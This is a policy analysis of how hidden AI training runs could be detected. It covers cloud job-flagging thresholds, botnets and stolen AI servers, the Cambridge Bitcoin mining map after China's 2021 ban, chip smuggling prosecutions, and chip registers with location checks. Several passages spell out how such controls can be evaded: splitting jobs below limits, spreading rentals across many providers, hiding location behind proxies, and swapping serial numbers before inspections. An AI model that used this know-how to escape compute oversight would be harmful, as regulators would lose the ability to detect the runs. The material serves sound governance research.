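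The procedure has two steps. The provider first checks each job's total operations, speed and bandwidth between servers against set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The provider then combines a customer's flagged jobs that follow one another, and those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, inspectors investigate. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can disguise a job by adding fake activity but cannot reduce the compute that training needs. They support the procedure with reasoning but do not test it on real jobs.

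Whether the procedure would flag Rahman's simulated run of 10^25 FLOP depends heavily on its limits. Dispersed training wastes nearly two-thirds of the compute in that run, so the 34 nodes would together perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, or 8 × 10^23 each. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs above 10^24. Each node's job would fall just below that limit and far below the speed limit, so it would reach the second step only if the links between the node's servers exceeded the bandwidth limit. Lowering the 10^24 limit to 10^23, in proportion to the EU's threshold of 10^25, would flag every node, but also any customer who ran 16 H100s at full speed for about ten weeks.

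The data exchange should be easier to notice. At 40 Mbit/s, each node would transfer about 320 terabytes over two years. Seferis and Fist accepted that their method would fail if the jobs exchanged almost no data, but they thought this unlikely, partly because the dispersed runs they knew of had produced models with at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 billion, which weakens their point about scale, but its participants still exchanged a lot of data, so it does not show that their method would fail.

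The assumption about providers is more fragile. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that these companies verify their customers and share records. This is reasonable for a cluster of thousands of chips, but a developer could rent 16 chips from each of many smaller companies, under different names. Kryś and colleagues think parallel jobs are hard to detect unless cloud companies share information.

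### Which methods need a cooperative host?

Most of these methods rely on help from whoever runs the machines or the building.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Could it find an undeclared, privately owned node? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic monitoring | Internet providers | Unlikely, as no tested method recognises training on a public network |
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | The cloud provider, or an owner whose chips have tamper-resistant readings | No |
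| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Whoever controls physical access to the chip | No |
| Comparison with declared work (Kimpson) | The same, and an operator who does not corrupt the examples | No |
| Cloud records (Heim and colleagues) | The cloud provider | No, only a rented one |
| Split-job detection (Seferis and Fist) | All relevant cloud providers | No, only rented ones |

The methods with the best test results therefore apply to chips that somebody has already found. They would help an inspector check a registered data centre, or help a cloud company check its customers, but they would not detect a developer with its own chips in rented industrial units.

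### Could a botnet train a large model?

Ordinary computers have very little of the computing power needed to train a model, even if a developer hijacked hundreds of thousands at once, as criminals have done for mining. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it had 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and was the first such pool to exceed 10^18 operations per second. The ordinary processors provided only about 6 per cent of that, which would have matched about 60 H100s if the total was 10^18. By the same measure, the half-million computers in the Smominru botnet would have matched about seven H100s, less than half of one node at the MIRI limit.

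This estimate could be several times too high or too low, because protein simulation and AI training use hardware differently. But it suggests that only a botnet with many GPUs would be worth considering. By the same calculation, Folding@home's GPUs were equivalent to about 950 H100s, more than the 544 in Rahman's simulated 10^25 run.

Memory would be the next obstacle. A miner's machines work independently, but a machine training a model needs its current parameters. At two bytes each, Covenant-72B's 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, and training needs considerably more. An Nvidia RTX 5080, a recent gaming card, has 16 gigabytes, so at least nine would have to share each copy of the model and exchange intermediate results over home connections at every step. Even updates that used 40 Mbit/s would take up most of an average American home's upload speed, and the owner would probably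 notice.

Hijacked computers are also unreliable, which would slow a botnet's training without necessarily stopping it. Even Meta's cluster had about one interruption every three hours. If a botnet had 10,000 machines and each owner switched theirs off once a day, a machine would disappear about every nine seconds. Rahman describes ways to cope with this, such as combining updates once most machines have sent them and adding late ones to the next round. Avraham and colleagues' run also shows that training can continue as owners come and go, though their model was fairly small.

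A developer who wanted secrecy would have another reason to avoid botnets, because security researchers who captured the malware could obtain parts of the model and its training text, rather than just the wallet address they might find in mining malware.

### Stolen AI servers

Servers that companies use for AI are a more realistic target, since they have suitable chips and fast connections. In 2024 the security company Oligo disclosed that attackers had broken into thousands of servers running Ray, a program for coordinating AI work, and had gone unnoticed for seven months. According to *É relatado o primeiro hackeamento em massa de servidores de inteligência artificial* (Metro World News, 2024), the attackers stole passwords and keys and used the servers' computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

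In a crime known as LLMjacking, thieves use stolen accounts to run language models at the victim's expense. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026, with bills of up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). In one case, an intruder ran up nearly that much in less than eight hours. Cryptojacking adds charges more slowly, so its victims have less warning.

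Some intruders go further and use the victim's chips directly. LB.ua's *FT* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that criminals and state-linked groups have installed their own models on companies' cloud servers. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who requested a larger allowance of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs in a victim's account, started several large machines and ran an AI system on them with the victim's data.

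None of these reports describes anyone training a large model on stolen machines, and attackers sometimes use even stolen AI access to set up mining. The security company Symantec set up a decoy AI server in 2026 and received instructions for the model to break into other systems and install cryptocurrency miners, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Thieves have good reason to prefer mining or running models to training them, because both pay immediately, while a half-trained model is worth little if the victim cuts off access.

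Cost alone would not rule out training on stolen computing time. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $560,000 at full speed, and perhaps $1.4 million at a more realistic 40 per cent. The largest thefts of computing time were worth about as much, but they happened within hours or days. An intruder using sixteen H100s would add about $770 a day to the owner's bill, which a large company could overlook for months, as the owners of the Ray servers overlooked their intruders. The owner would want to find the training, though, so the chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari use could reveal it unless the intruder had also taken control of the monitoring software.

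## Where did the miners go after China's 2021 ban, and how was it measured?

In the summer of 2021 China closed most of its Bitcoin mining industry, then the world's largest. Anyone could see from the public blocks that the world's hashrate fell and then recovered over the next six months. The blocks did not show where the machines had gone, so researchers relied on a map that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance compiled from mining pool data. For two months the map showed no mining in China. It then showed more than a fifth of the world's hashrate there, and the centre concluded that many miners had probably never left.

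### China's share before the ban

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) put China's share of the world's hashrate at 75.5 per cent in September 2019 and 46 per cent in April 2021, before the national crackdown began. Over the same period, the American share grew from 4.1 to 16.8 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 1.4 to 8.2 per cent. Russia had 6.8 per cent in April 2021 and Iran had 4.6 per cent. Press reports of the ban often used the older Chinese share, such as an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press that gave it as nearly 80 per cent.

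The pool data also confirmed a seasonal migration that people in the industry had long described. Many Chinese miners ran their machines in Xinjiang, in the north-west, during the dry season, mostly on coal power, and moved them to Sichuan, in the south-west, during the rainy season to use cheap hydropower. During 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 per cent. By 2021, therefore, Chinese miners had experience of moving a large part of the industry within a few months.

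### How the authorities closed the mines

Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich northern region with about 8 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining, acted first. According to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021), the regional government drafted a plan in February to end all cryptocurrency mining, then set up a platform where the public could report mines. On 25 May it proposed heavy penalties for operators. Local officials hoped the closures would help them meet mandatory energy-use targets, whereas Vice-Premier Liu He ordered a national crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading on 21 May to protect economic stability.

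Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan took similar action in the following weeks, and Qinghai also encouraged citizens to report illegal mines. Many miners expected Sichuan to be more lenient because its hydropower produces few emissions. In mid-June, however, Sichuan government documents naming 26 mining projects that officials had inspected circulated online. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that one document gave local authorities until 25 June to finish inspections and cut off the electricity. The provincial energy bureau would not yet confirm that the documents were genuine, but people in the industry did.

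AFP reported an earlier deadline of Sunday 20 June for power companies to stop supplying mines. Chinese media said that supply across the province stopped at midnight that day. The notice also told local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation" for other mines. A former miner told AFP that teams of officials had come to check that operators had shut down and removed their machines.

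The largest mines were easy for the authorities to find. Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021 and calculated that this would save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Science and Technology Daily. That is an average of about 17 megawatts per project, or roughly 5,000 machines drawing 3.3 kilowatts each. Power companies know which customers use that much electricity, so officials could work from lists and order the company to disconnect each site.

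Mines that bought electricity directly from a power station were harder to cut off, because the grid company did not supply them. In Yunnan, small and medium-sized hydropower plants sold electricity to miners this way. The province's energy bureau announced in December that it had ended these illegal sales, which it put at about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant 230 megawatts.

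The order that began the nationwide campaign in September banned such direct supply and barred operators from passing off mines as data centres. It also imposed a surcharge of 0.30 yuan (about $0.05) per kilowatt-hour on mining projects until they closed. The surcharge alone equals the electricity price that the Cambridge index assumes miners pay. Hainan province set its surcharge at 0.80 yuan. Science and Technology Daily reported that China had closed nearly all its large mines by the end of the year.

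### What the hashrate proved

The world's hashrate fell to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, a week after the power cuts in Sichuan. By 21 December it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). In February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

The fall in hashrate is strong evidence that a very large number of machines stopped, because miners cannot fake blocks and would not have given up their income without a reason. The recovery is equally strong evidence that machines with about the same total hashrate started up over the next six months. If they all ran at 100 TH/s, as the newest models did, the recovery would have taken about 1.4 million machines, or 7,700 a day. But the hashrate doesn't show whether these were the machines that had stopped, since manufacturers were still selling new ones.

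The depth of the fall is harder to explain. If China had 46 per cent of the hashrate and all of it stopped, the rest of the world should still have produced about 105 of the original 194 EH/s, but the low was little more than half of that 105. Chance accounts for part of the difference. Blocks were arriving so slowly that the estimate for 27 June probably rests on only 50 or 60 of them, so an error of 13 or 14 per cent would be normal, and the lowest day in a month is likely to be one when miners were unlucky.

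Monthly averages are more reliable. Cambridge's figures for the United States imply that the network averaged about 149 EH/s in January 2021, 120 in June and 121 in August. The averages still don't rule out another explanation, that the map understated China's share in April because some Chinese miners were already hiding their location.

### How the Cambridge map works

The map relies on what pools know about their members. Four pools supplied data: BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry. Each sorted its members' IP addresses by country, added up the hashrate for each country and sent Cambridge only the totals. Cambridge never saw the addresses, an arrangement that protected miners' privacy and probably made pools more willing to take part. Its researchers then combined the pools' figures and applied the result to the whole network:

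country's hashrate ≈ network hashrate × (partner pools' hashrate in that country / partner pools' total hashrate)

The partner pools had between 32 and 38 per cent of the world's hashrate, depending on the period. When they had a third, every 1 EH/s they reported in a country added 3 EH/s to the map, and any error tripled too.

The calculation assumes that a miner's IP address shows where the machines are, and that miners in the partner pools are spread around the world in the same way as other miners. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance acknowledges weaknesses in both assumptions. Pools that began in China dominated the sample, although they also had many foreign customers. The researchers compared what each pool reported with public data from services such as Coin Metrics. Because pools usually label the blocks they find, this comparison can confirm a pool's hashrate, but not where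 its machines are.

Cambridge considered listing mines one by one instead, but rejected the idea because the list would be laborious to maintain, would leave out some mines and could expose their operators. The American government's list of 137 mines was also incomplete.

Before the ban, the researchers knew that some miners hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, a server that relays a user's traffic so that it seems to come from the server's location. One pool's data showed far too much hashrate in the coastal province of Zhejiang. The researchers assumed that miners elsewhere in China were using proxies there, and divided Zhejiang's hashrate among the other provinces in proportion to their size. They could make this correction because they knew that Zhejiang was an unlikely place for so much mining.

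### Where the hashrate reappeared

Cambridge published the map's last update in May 2022, covering September 2021 to January 2022. The table compares January 2022 with August 2021. The network totals, as well as Kazakhstan's hashrate in August and China's in January, are calculated from the centre's other figures.

| Country | Share, August 2021 | EH/s | Share, January 2022 | EH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
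| United States | 35.40% | 42.74 | 37.84% | 70.97 |
| Kazakhstan | 18.10% | 21.9 | 13.22% | 24.79 |
| Russia | 11.23% | 13.56 | 4.66% | 8.74 |
| Canada | 9.55% | 11.54 | 6.48% | 12.15 |
| Iran | 3.11% | 3.75 | 0.12% | 0.23 |
| China | 0% | 0 | 21.11% | 39.6 |
| Whole network | 100% | 120.7 | 100% | 187.6 |

The United States gained the most of any country outside China. Its hashrate was already growing before the ban, from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 EH/s in June, and then rose by another 16.6 EH/s in two months. By December, 31 per cent of American mining was in Georgia, with about 11 per cent each in Texas and Kentucky. Cambridge suggests that cheap electricity, available space and favourable laws attracted miners to these states.

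Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang and has plentiful energy. Caixin reported that the Chinese company MClouds planned to move there, while Bitdeer, also Chinese, planned to move to Europe and North America. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts followed towards the end of the year, and a week-long internet outage in January 2022 forced miners to stop. The government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered mines. Kazakhstan's hashrate in January was only 9 per cent below its peak, but its share of the global total had fallen by more than a quarter since August because the rest of the network had grown.

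Canada's share fell for the same reason, although its hashrate rose slightly. Russia's hashrate fell by more than a third, which surprised the Cambridge researchers because they had expected Russia's energy reserves to attract Chinese miners. They suggested that miners were worried about the central bank's campaign to outlaw mining.

A change in the data may also have lowered Russia's measured share. ViaBTC stopped supplying figures after November 2021, and TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) says that ViaBTC has many Russian customers. If it already did in 2021, Russia's share would have fallen when ViaBTC left the sample, even if Russian mining had not declined. Iran's near disappearance from the data may be misleading too, because American sanctions give its miners a reason to hide their location from pools.

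### Why China's share jumped from zero

According to the pools, China had no hashrate in July and August 2021. In September it had 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29 per cent of the world total, more than any country except the United States.

At 100 TH/s each, 30 EH/s would take about 300,000 machines, which would draw almost 2 gigawatts at the network's average efficiency for 2021. Cambridge thought it very unlikely that miners had found or built enough hidden sites for this in a single month. It believes that many miners stayed in China after the ban and at first used foreign proxies, which made them look like customers in other countries. Over the following weeks, it thinks, they grew more confident and switched to proxies inside China, so their hashrate suddenly reappeared on the map.

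Miners might also have switched off their machines during the summer inspections and then restarted them at the same sites, without building anything new. Between August and September, the network's total hashrate rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 to 137, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30 EH/s. Restarted machines could therefore explain at most about half of China's increase, unless miners in other countries shut down 14 or 15 EH/s in the same month. That is unlikely, because miners who had left China were setting up machines abroad at the time.

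On this reasoning, at least 14 EH/s of the hashrate that the map placed in other countries in August was probably in China. China's share that month would then have been at least 12 per cent instead of zero. If all the machines that appeared in September had been running in August, the share would have been 25 per cent. The range is approximate because the map extrapolates from about a third of the network, and the partner pools' share of the hashrate also changed that autumn.

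Other evidence shows that mining continued in China. Provincial searches for mining addresses that autumn found thousands of small miners, but most were mining other currencies. Jiangsu's total of about 10 PH/s was one three-thousandth of the 30 EH/s that the map showed for the whole country. If the map was roughly right, nearly all the Bitcoin mining was elsewhere in the country. Cambridge says that underground miners relied mainly on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

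The figures also cast doubt on a claim in Global Times, a state newspaper, that more than 90 per cent of China's Bitcoin mining capacity had been shut down after the closures in Sichuan. If the network was about as large in April as in January, China's 46 per cent share was about 69 EH/s. The September figure is 44 per cent of that. Some of the machines running in September may have been off in June, but the ban had clearly not removed nine-tenths of the industry for good.

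### A map that depends on miners' honesty

In January 2022, Cambridge's map showed Germany with 3.06 per cent of the world's hashrate and Ireland with 1.97 per cent, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either country. Their combined 9.4 EH/s was more than the map showed for Russia. The likely explanation is that both countries have many servers that miners can use as proxies.

The researchers could recognise this error only because they knew that Germany and Ireland had little mining. In the pools' data, a proxy in Texas looks the same as a miner in Texas, so the 5 per cent is a minimum for the share of hashrate that the map put in the wrong country. Nobody can calculate the true share from that data.

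Cambridge argues that the problem is usually moderate because a distant proxy reduces a miner's income, but the loss is small. After someone finds a block, a miner keeps working on an outdated job until the pool's next message arrives, and a proxy on another continent delays that message. Blocks are found about every 600 seconds, so a delay of 0.2 seconds wastes about 0.03 per cent of the miner's work. A similar delay in sending back a winning hash wastes about as much again. A miner who fears losing all his machines would readily accept that loss.

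The map is probably accurate in normal times because most miners have no reason to hide. It clearly showed the movement between Xinjiang and Sichuan when both places tolerated mining. Once China banned mining, the miners the authorities most wanted to find had the strongest reason to falsify the only data the map used. Cambridge accepts that its method is weakest after a shock like the ban.

The pools' own rules could also distort the figures. Several pools turned away mainland Chinese miners in autumn 2021, so any who wanted to stay had to appear to be somewhere else. But the map showed China with 21 per cent of the hashrate in January 2022, so many miners at the partner pools were still connecting from Chinese addresses.

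### Estimates since 2022

Cambridge has not extended the map beyond January 2022. Its 2025 survey of mining companies can't fill the gap because, according to CoinGeek, it included no data on China. The most widely quoted figures now come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the American company Luxor. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines pool data with records of trade in mining machines and of firmware use (firmware is the software built into a machine). Luxor runs a pool, trades machines and sells firmware, so it has some of this information from its own business.

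Trade records are harder to falsify with a proxy, since a seller usually knows roughly where a machine is going. But Luxor sees only part of the trade, and outsiders can't check how it weights the sources, so its figures for China are not directly comparable with Cambridge's, which are shown before them here.

| Period | Source | China's share | EH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Cambridge | 75.5% | – |
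| April 2021 | Cambridge | 46% | – |
| July and August 2021 | Cambridge | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | Cambridge | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | Cambridge | 21.1% | 40 |
| October 2025 | Hashrate Index | 14.1% | 145 |
| March 2026 | Hashrate Index | 12.0% | 120 |
| June 2026 | Hashrate Index | 12.2% | 115 |

The October 2025 figure is from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and the 2026 figures are from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). In all three, China is third behind the United States and Russia. Kazakhstan, with about 15 EH/s, has dropped out of the top ten.

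China's hashrate has almost tripled since January 2022, from 40 EH/s to 115 EH/s, although its share of the global total has fallen. Its electricity use has probably changed much less, because mining machines have become more efficient. At the 2021 network average of 63.6 J/TH, 40 EH/s would have drawn about 2.5 gigawatts. At 25 J/TH, close to what the Cambridge index assumed for mid-2024, 115 EH/s would draw about 2.9 gigawatts. Underground miners may well use older machines than average, in which case both power figures are too low.

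Like the Cambridge map, these estimates show how much mining there is in each country, but don't track machines moving between countries. The newsletter article *Bitcoin Miners Built an Empire. AI Wants the Power*, from In Bitcoin We Trust, makes this point about Luxor's update of 5 October 2026. The update put the world's hashrate at 941 EH/s, almost unchanged from the previous quarter, while the American share slipped to 35.6 per cent. An unchanged total can hide closures in one country and expansion in another.

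### The Xinjiang crackdown

Luxor gives no breakdown by province, so the best clues to where Chinese miners are now come from machine sellers. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that brokers and distributors shipped large batches to Xinjiang throughout 2025. Xinjiang covers a sixth of China and has plenty of energy and few people. Anonymous posts that autumn claimed that police had raided mines there and seized hundreds of thousands of machines, but TheMinerMag could not confirm these claims.

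In mid-December 2025 the hashrate fell sharply. Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of the machine maker Canaan, wrote on social media that it had dropped by about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had stopped in China. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) quotes an anonymous industry source who gave the same figure and attributed the drop to inspections ordered by the central government. Harper estimates the power involved at 1.3 to 1.63 gigawatts, assuming the typical machine was an Antminer S19.

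A loss of 100 EH/s is inconsistent with 400,000 machines drawing 1.3 gigawatts. An S19 runs at about 95 TH/s, so 400,000 of them would produce 38 EH/s. To reach 100 EH/s on 1.3 gigawatts, the machines would have to average 13 J/TH, which only the newest models can approach. The number of machines and the power could both be right, but then the lost hashrate was probably well below 100 EH/s.

TheEnergyMag checked the claim against the hashrate that individual pools reported. Most of the fall came from pools that serve North America. Foundry's hashrate dropped by about 180 EH/s within hours, and Luxor's also fell, for a combined drop of about 200 EH/s. A cold spell had pushed up demand for electricity in parts of the United States, and miners there were switching off. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s in total, but they have customers in many countries, including the United States.

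By 17 December the pools' combined hashrate was only about 20 EH/s below its level before the fall. A day later most pools had recovered, but SpiderPool was still down about 20 EH/s, which TheEnergyMag considers a better indication of the lasting loss in Xinjiang. It adds that other miners there may have switched off during the inspections and quietly restarted. Such a brief shutdown would be almost impossible to distinguish from the effect of American weather.

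Litecoin may have lost more. Its hashrate fell 22 per cent, from 3.38 to 2.65 PH/s, and had not recovered when TheEnergyMag published its analysis. Litecoin miners use different machines from Bitcoin miners, so an estimate of Chinese mining based on Bitcoin alone would miss these closures.

Luxor's figures are consistent with a modest lasting loss. Its estimate for China fell by 25 EH/s, or 17 per cent, between October 2025 and March 2026, while its estimate for the United States fell by 4 per cent. Philpot attributes China's decline over the past year to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. But between March and June 2026 China's hashrate fell by 4 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in Russia and 8 per cent in the United States. Low bitcoin prices were pushing miners everywhere to switch off older machines, which could explain that decline even without inspections.

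Several accounts suggest that the authorities had tolerated some of this mining. Harper writes that favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party has allowed pockets of mining to survive. According to TheEnergyMag, officials left remote mines in Xinjiang alone as long as their operators stayed discreet. The inspections seem to have begun after operators advertised their sites on social media, including TikTok and Rednote. If so, the mines probably survived until then more because local officials did not want to close them than because they were well hidden.

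## Would AI chips move abroad or go underground as mining machines did?

AI chips have already moved abroad and gone underground. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers have taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China despite American export controls. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. A few dozen AI chips are easier to move and hide than a mine, because they are worth far more for their weight and use little electricity. But a cluster big enough for a conventional frontier training run is harder to move than a mine, because few places can power it.

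### Value, weight and power

Miners could leave China within months partly because a mining machine is a self-contained box that one person can lift. It needs only electricity and a slow internet connection, and it earns the same in Texas as in Sichuan.

A server with eight H100s is heavier than a mining machine but far more valuable. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes a purchase of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. A 140 TH/s mining machine would bring in only about $1,600 a year before electricity costs, at the March 2026 bitcoin price and a network hashrate of 1,000 EH/s. The table uses an assumed price of $2,000 for such a machine and rough weights for both.

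| | Mining machine | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2,000 | $281,000 |
| Weight | 15 kg | 130 kg |
| Maximum power | 3.3 kW | 10.2 kW |
| Value per kilogram | $130 | $2,200 |
| Value per kilowatt | $600 | $27,600 |
| A year's electricity at $0.05 per kWh | $1,450 | $4,500 |

If air freight costs $10 a kilogram, flying the mining machine abroad adds 7.5 per cent to its price, but flying the server adds less than 0.5 per cent. Electricity matters even more. A year's electricity for the mining machine costs nearly three-quarters of the machine's price, so miners have to go where power is cheap. For the server it costs less than 2 per cent of the price, so the owner can pay ordinary rates almost anywhere.

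### The hosting shortage of 2021

The main obstacle for miners leaving China was finding somewhere to plug in their machines. New machines sat in warehouses in 2021, and the world's hashrate took six months to recover. China's share before the ban, about 69 EH/s, would have drawn roughly 4.4 gigawatts at the network's average efficiency. Sites abroad could not supply that much at once.

A developer who wanted to move a 100-megawatt AI cluster would face the same obstacle. New grid connections in the United States now take three to five years (Wu 2026, *Where AI meets blockchain*), and the rest of the AI industry is competing for them.

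Dispersed training largely avoids the shortage of sites that miners faced in 2021. The 34 nodes in Rahman's simulated run of 10^25 FLOP would together draw 680 kilowatts, and each could fit in an ordinary industrial unit. Even 660,000 H100s would draw only about 0.9 gigawatts, a fifth of what the Chinese miners needed. The shortage slowed the move of a whole industry, but it gives little reason to expect that a lack of sites would stop one hidden run.

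AI training needs better connections and more skilled staff than mining. A link of 100 Mbit/s is easy to get in a city but may not exist at a remote hydropower station. Rahman calculates from Meta's records that hardware failed once per 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, 544 chips would have a failure about every four days, or roughly 190 over two years. A few technicians could handle the repairs, but each would know something about the operation.

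Nvidia argues that dependence on its support also protects against smuggling. A spokesman told Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, that the company does not support or repair restricted products, and that this makes it very difficult to build a data centre from smuggled chips. The size of the trade suggests that many buyers manage without that support.

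### How smugglers were caught

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises five prosecutions with 14 defendants, who are accused of using companies that looked legitimate, sending goods through Southeast Asia and changing the packaging. One buyer, Janford Realtor, was a property company that had never completed a property deal. Maruccia reports that its suppliers received wire transfers from China.

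In the largest case, prosecutors charged a senior vice-president of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two others in March 2026, alleging that they had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers and diverted at least $510 million worth to China, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The vice-president has pleaded not guilty. One of the others, a broker, pleaded guilty in November 2026.

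Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, but prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. The indictment also cites a recording from December 2025 in which the broker and others replaced serial numbers the night before a government inspection. Inspectors who count boxes and read labels can therefore miss a large diversion. To detect one, they would have to switch the machines on or have the chips identify themselves.

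In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At the usual eight chips each, those servers would hold about 590 chips, more than the 544 H100s in Rahman's run, and each B300 is considerably faster than an H100. The case in which the buyer paid $7.6 million for 27 servers involves more than $300 million of equipment. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, enough for 15 such runs.

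Journalists have also traced chips. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

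The published evidence in these cases consists mostly of payments, purchase orders, company records and recordings. As with mining raids, it covers only people who got caught, and most of the known deals were large. At $281,000 per server, 544 H100s would cost $19 million, and a buyer could split the order among many sellers.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can leave the chips where they are and use them over the internet from another country. Some Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres this way, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

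An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing power. An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the limit is about 758 chips. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. "Linked data centers" that share a workload count as one, so splitting a run between sites does not avoid the limit.

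Rahman's 544-chip run, at about 8.6 million units, would stay below the threshold without any splitting. The rule was written for companies that rent thousands of chips, and a slow run lasting two years needs far fewer. The rule also depends on the data centre knowing its customers. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign.

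The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Malaysia says it will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). When miners left China in 2021, no supplier or government had comparable influence over the countries that received them.

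### A register of chips

Nobody had a list of mining machines when China banned mining, so the authorities could not tell which ones were missing. Some countries set up registers after the machines had spread. Kazakhstan closed unregistered mines during its power shortage. Russia has required mining businesses to register with the tax service since November 2024, but exempts individuals who use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, enough for two or three modern machines. Russian police have kept finding mines running on stolen electricity, whose operators have little reason to register.

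A voluntary register can also contain machines that do not exist. Wu gives the example of io.net, a network through which owners rent out their GPUs. It lists 327,000 devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Some of the difference comes from old registrations, and some from a 2024 attack that flooded the system with fake devices.

A chip register would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. Rahman considers it especially effective against dispersed training, which wastes compute and therefore needs more chips than a single cluster. Its weakness is that it could miss chips that already exist. MIRI proposes that the parties to its treaty locate a very large percentage of existing chips on the day the treaty begins. If they found 99 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 200,000 would be enough for more than 360 runs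 like Rahman's. The register would work much better for chips made afterwards, because factories could register each one before selling it.

### Chips that report their location

A register gives the address where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. In the method Rahman describes, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond,

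maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai. A slow answer is inconclusive, since the connection may be slow. The check can show that a chip has not left a region, which is what export controls require, but even an answer within one millisecond only places the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. An inspector would still need an address to find a node in that area.

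Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates a chip's location from server readings and the delay in its replies, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool runs as software on the customer's server, and that only Blackwell and newer chips can prove their identity cryptographically. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and the tool doesn't show who is using a chip.

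The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further and require location checks on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but it had not become law by early December.

Rahman points out that the authorities would notice if a large number of chips stopped responding. To catch a small run, the number that prompts an alert would have to be low. If owners scrapped or lost 1 per cent of 20 million chips each year, 200,000 would stop responding for ordinary reasons, and someone would have to check each of them to notice another 544.

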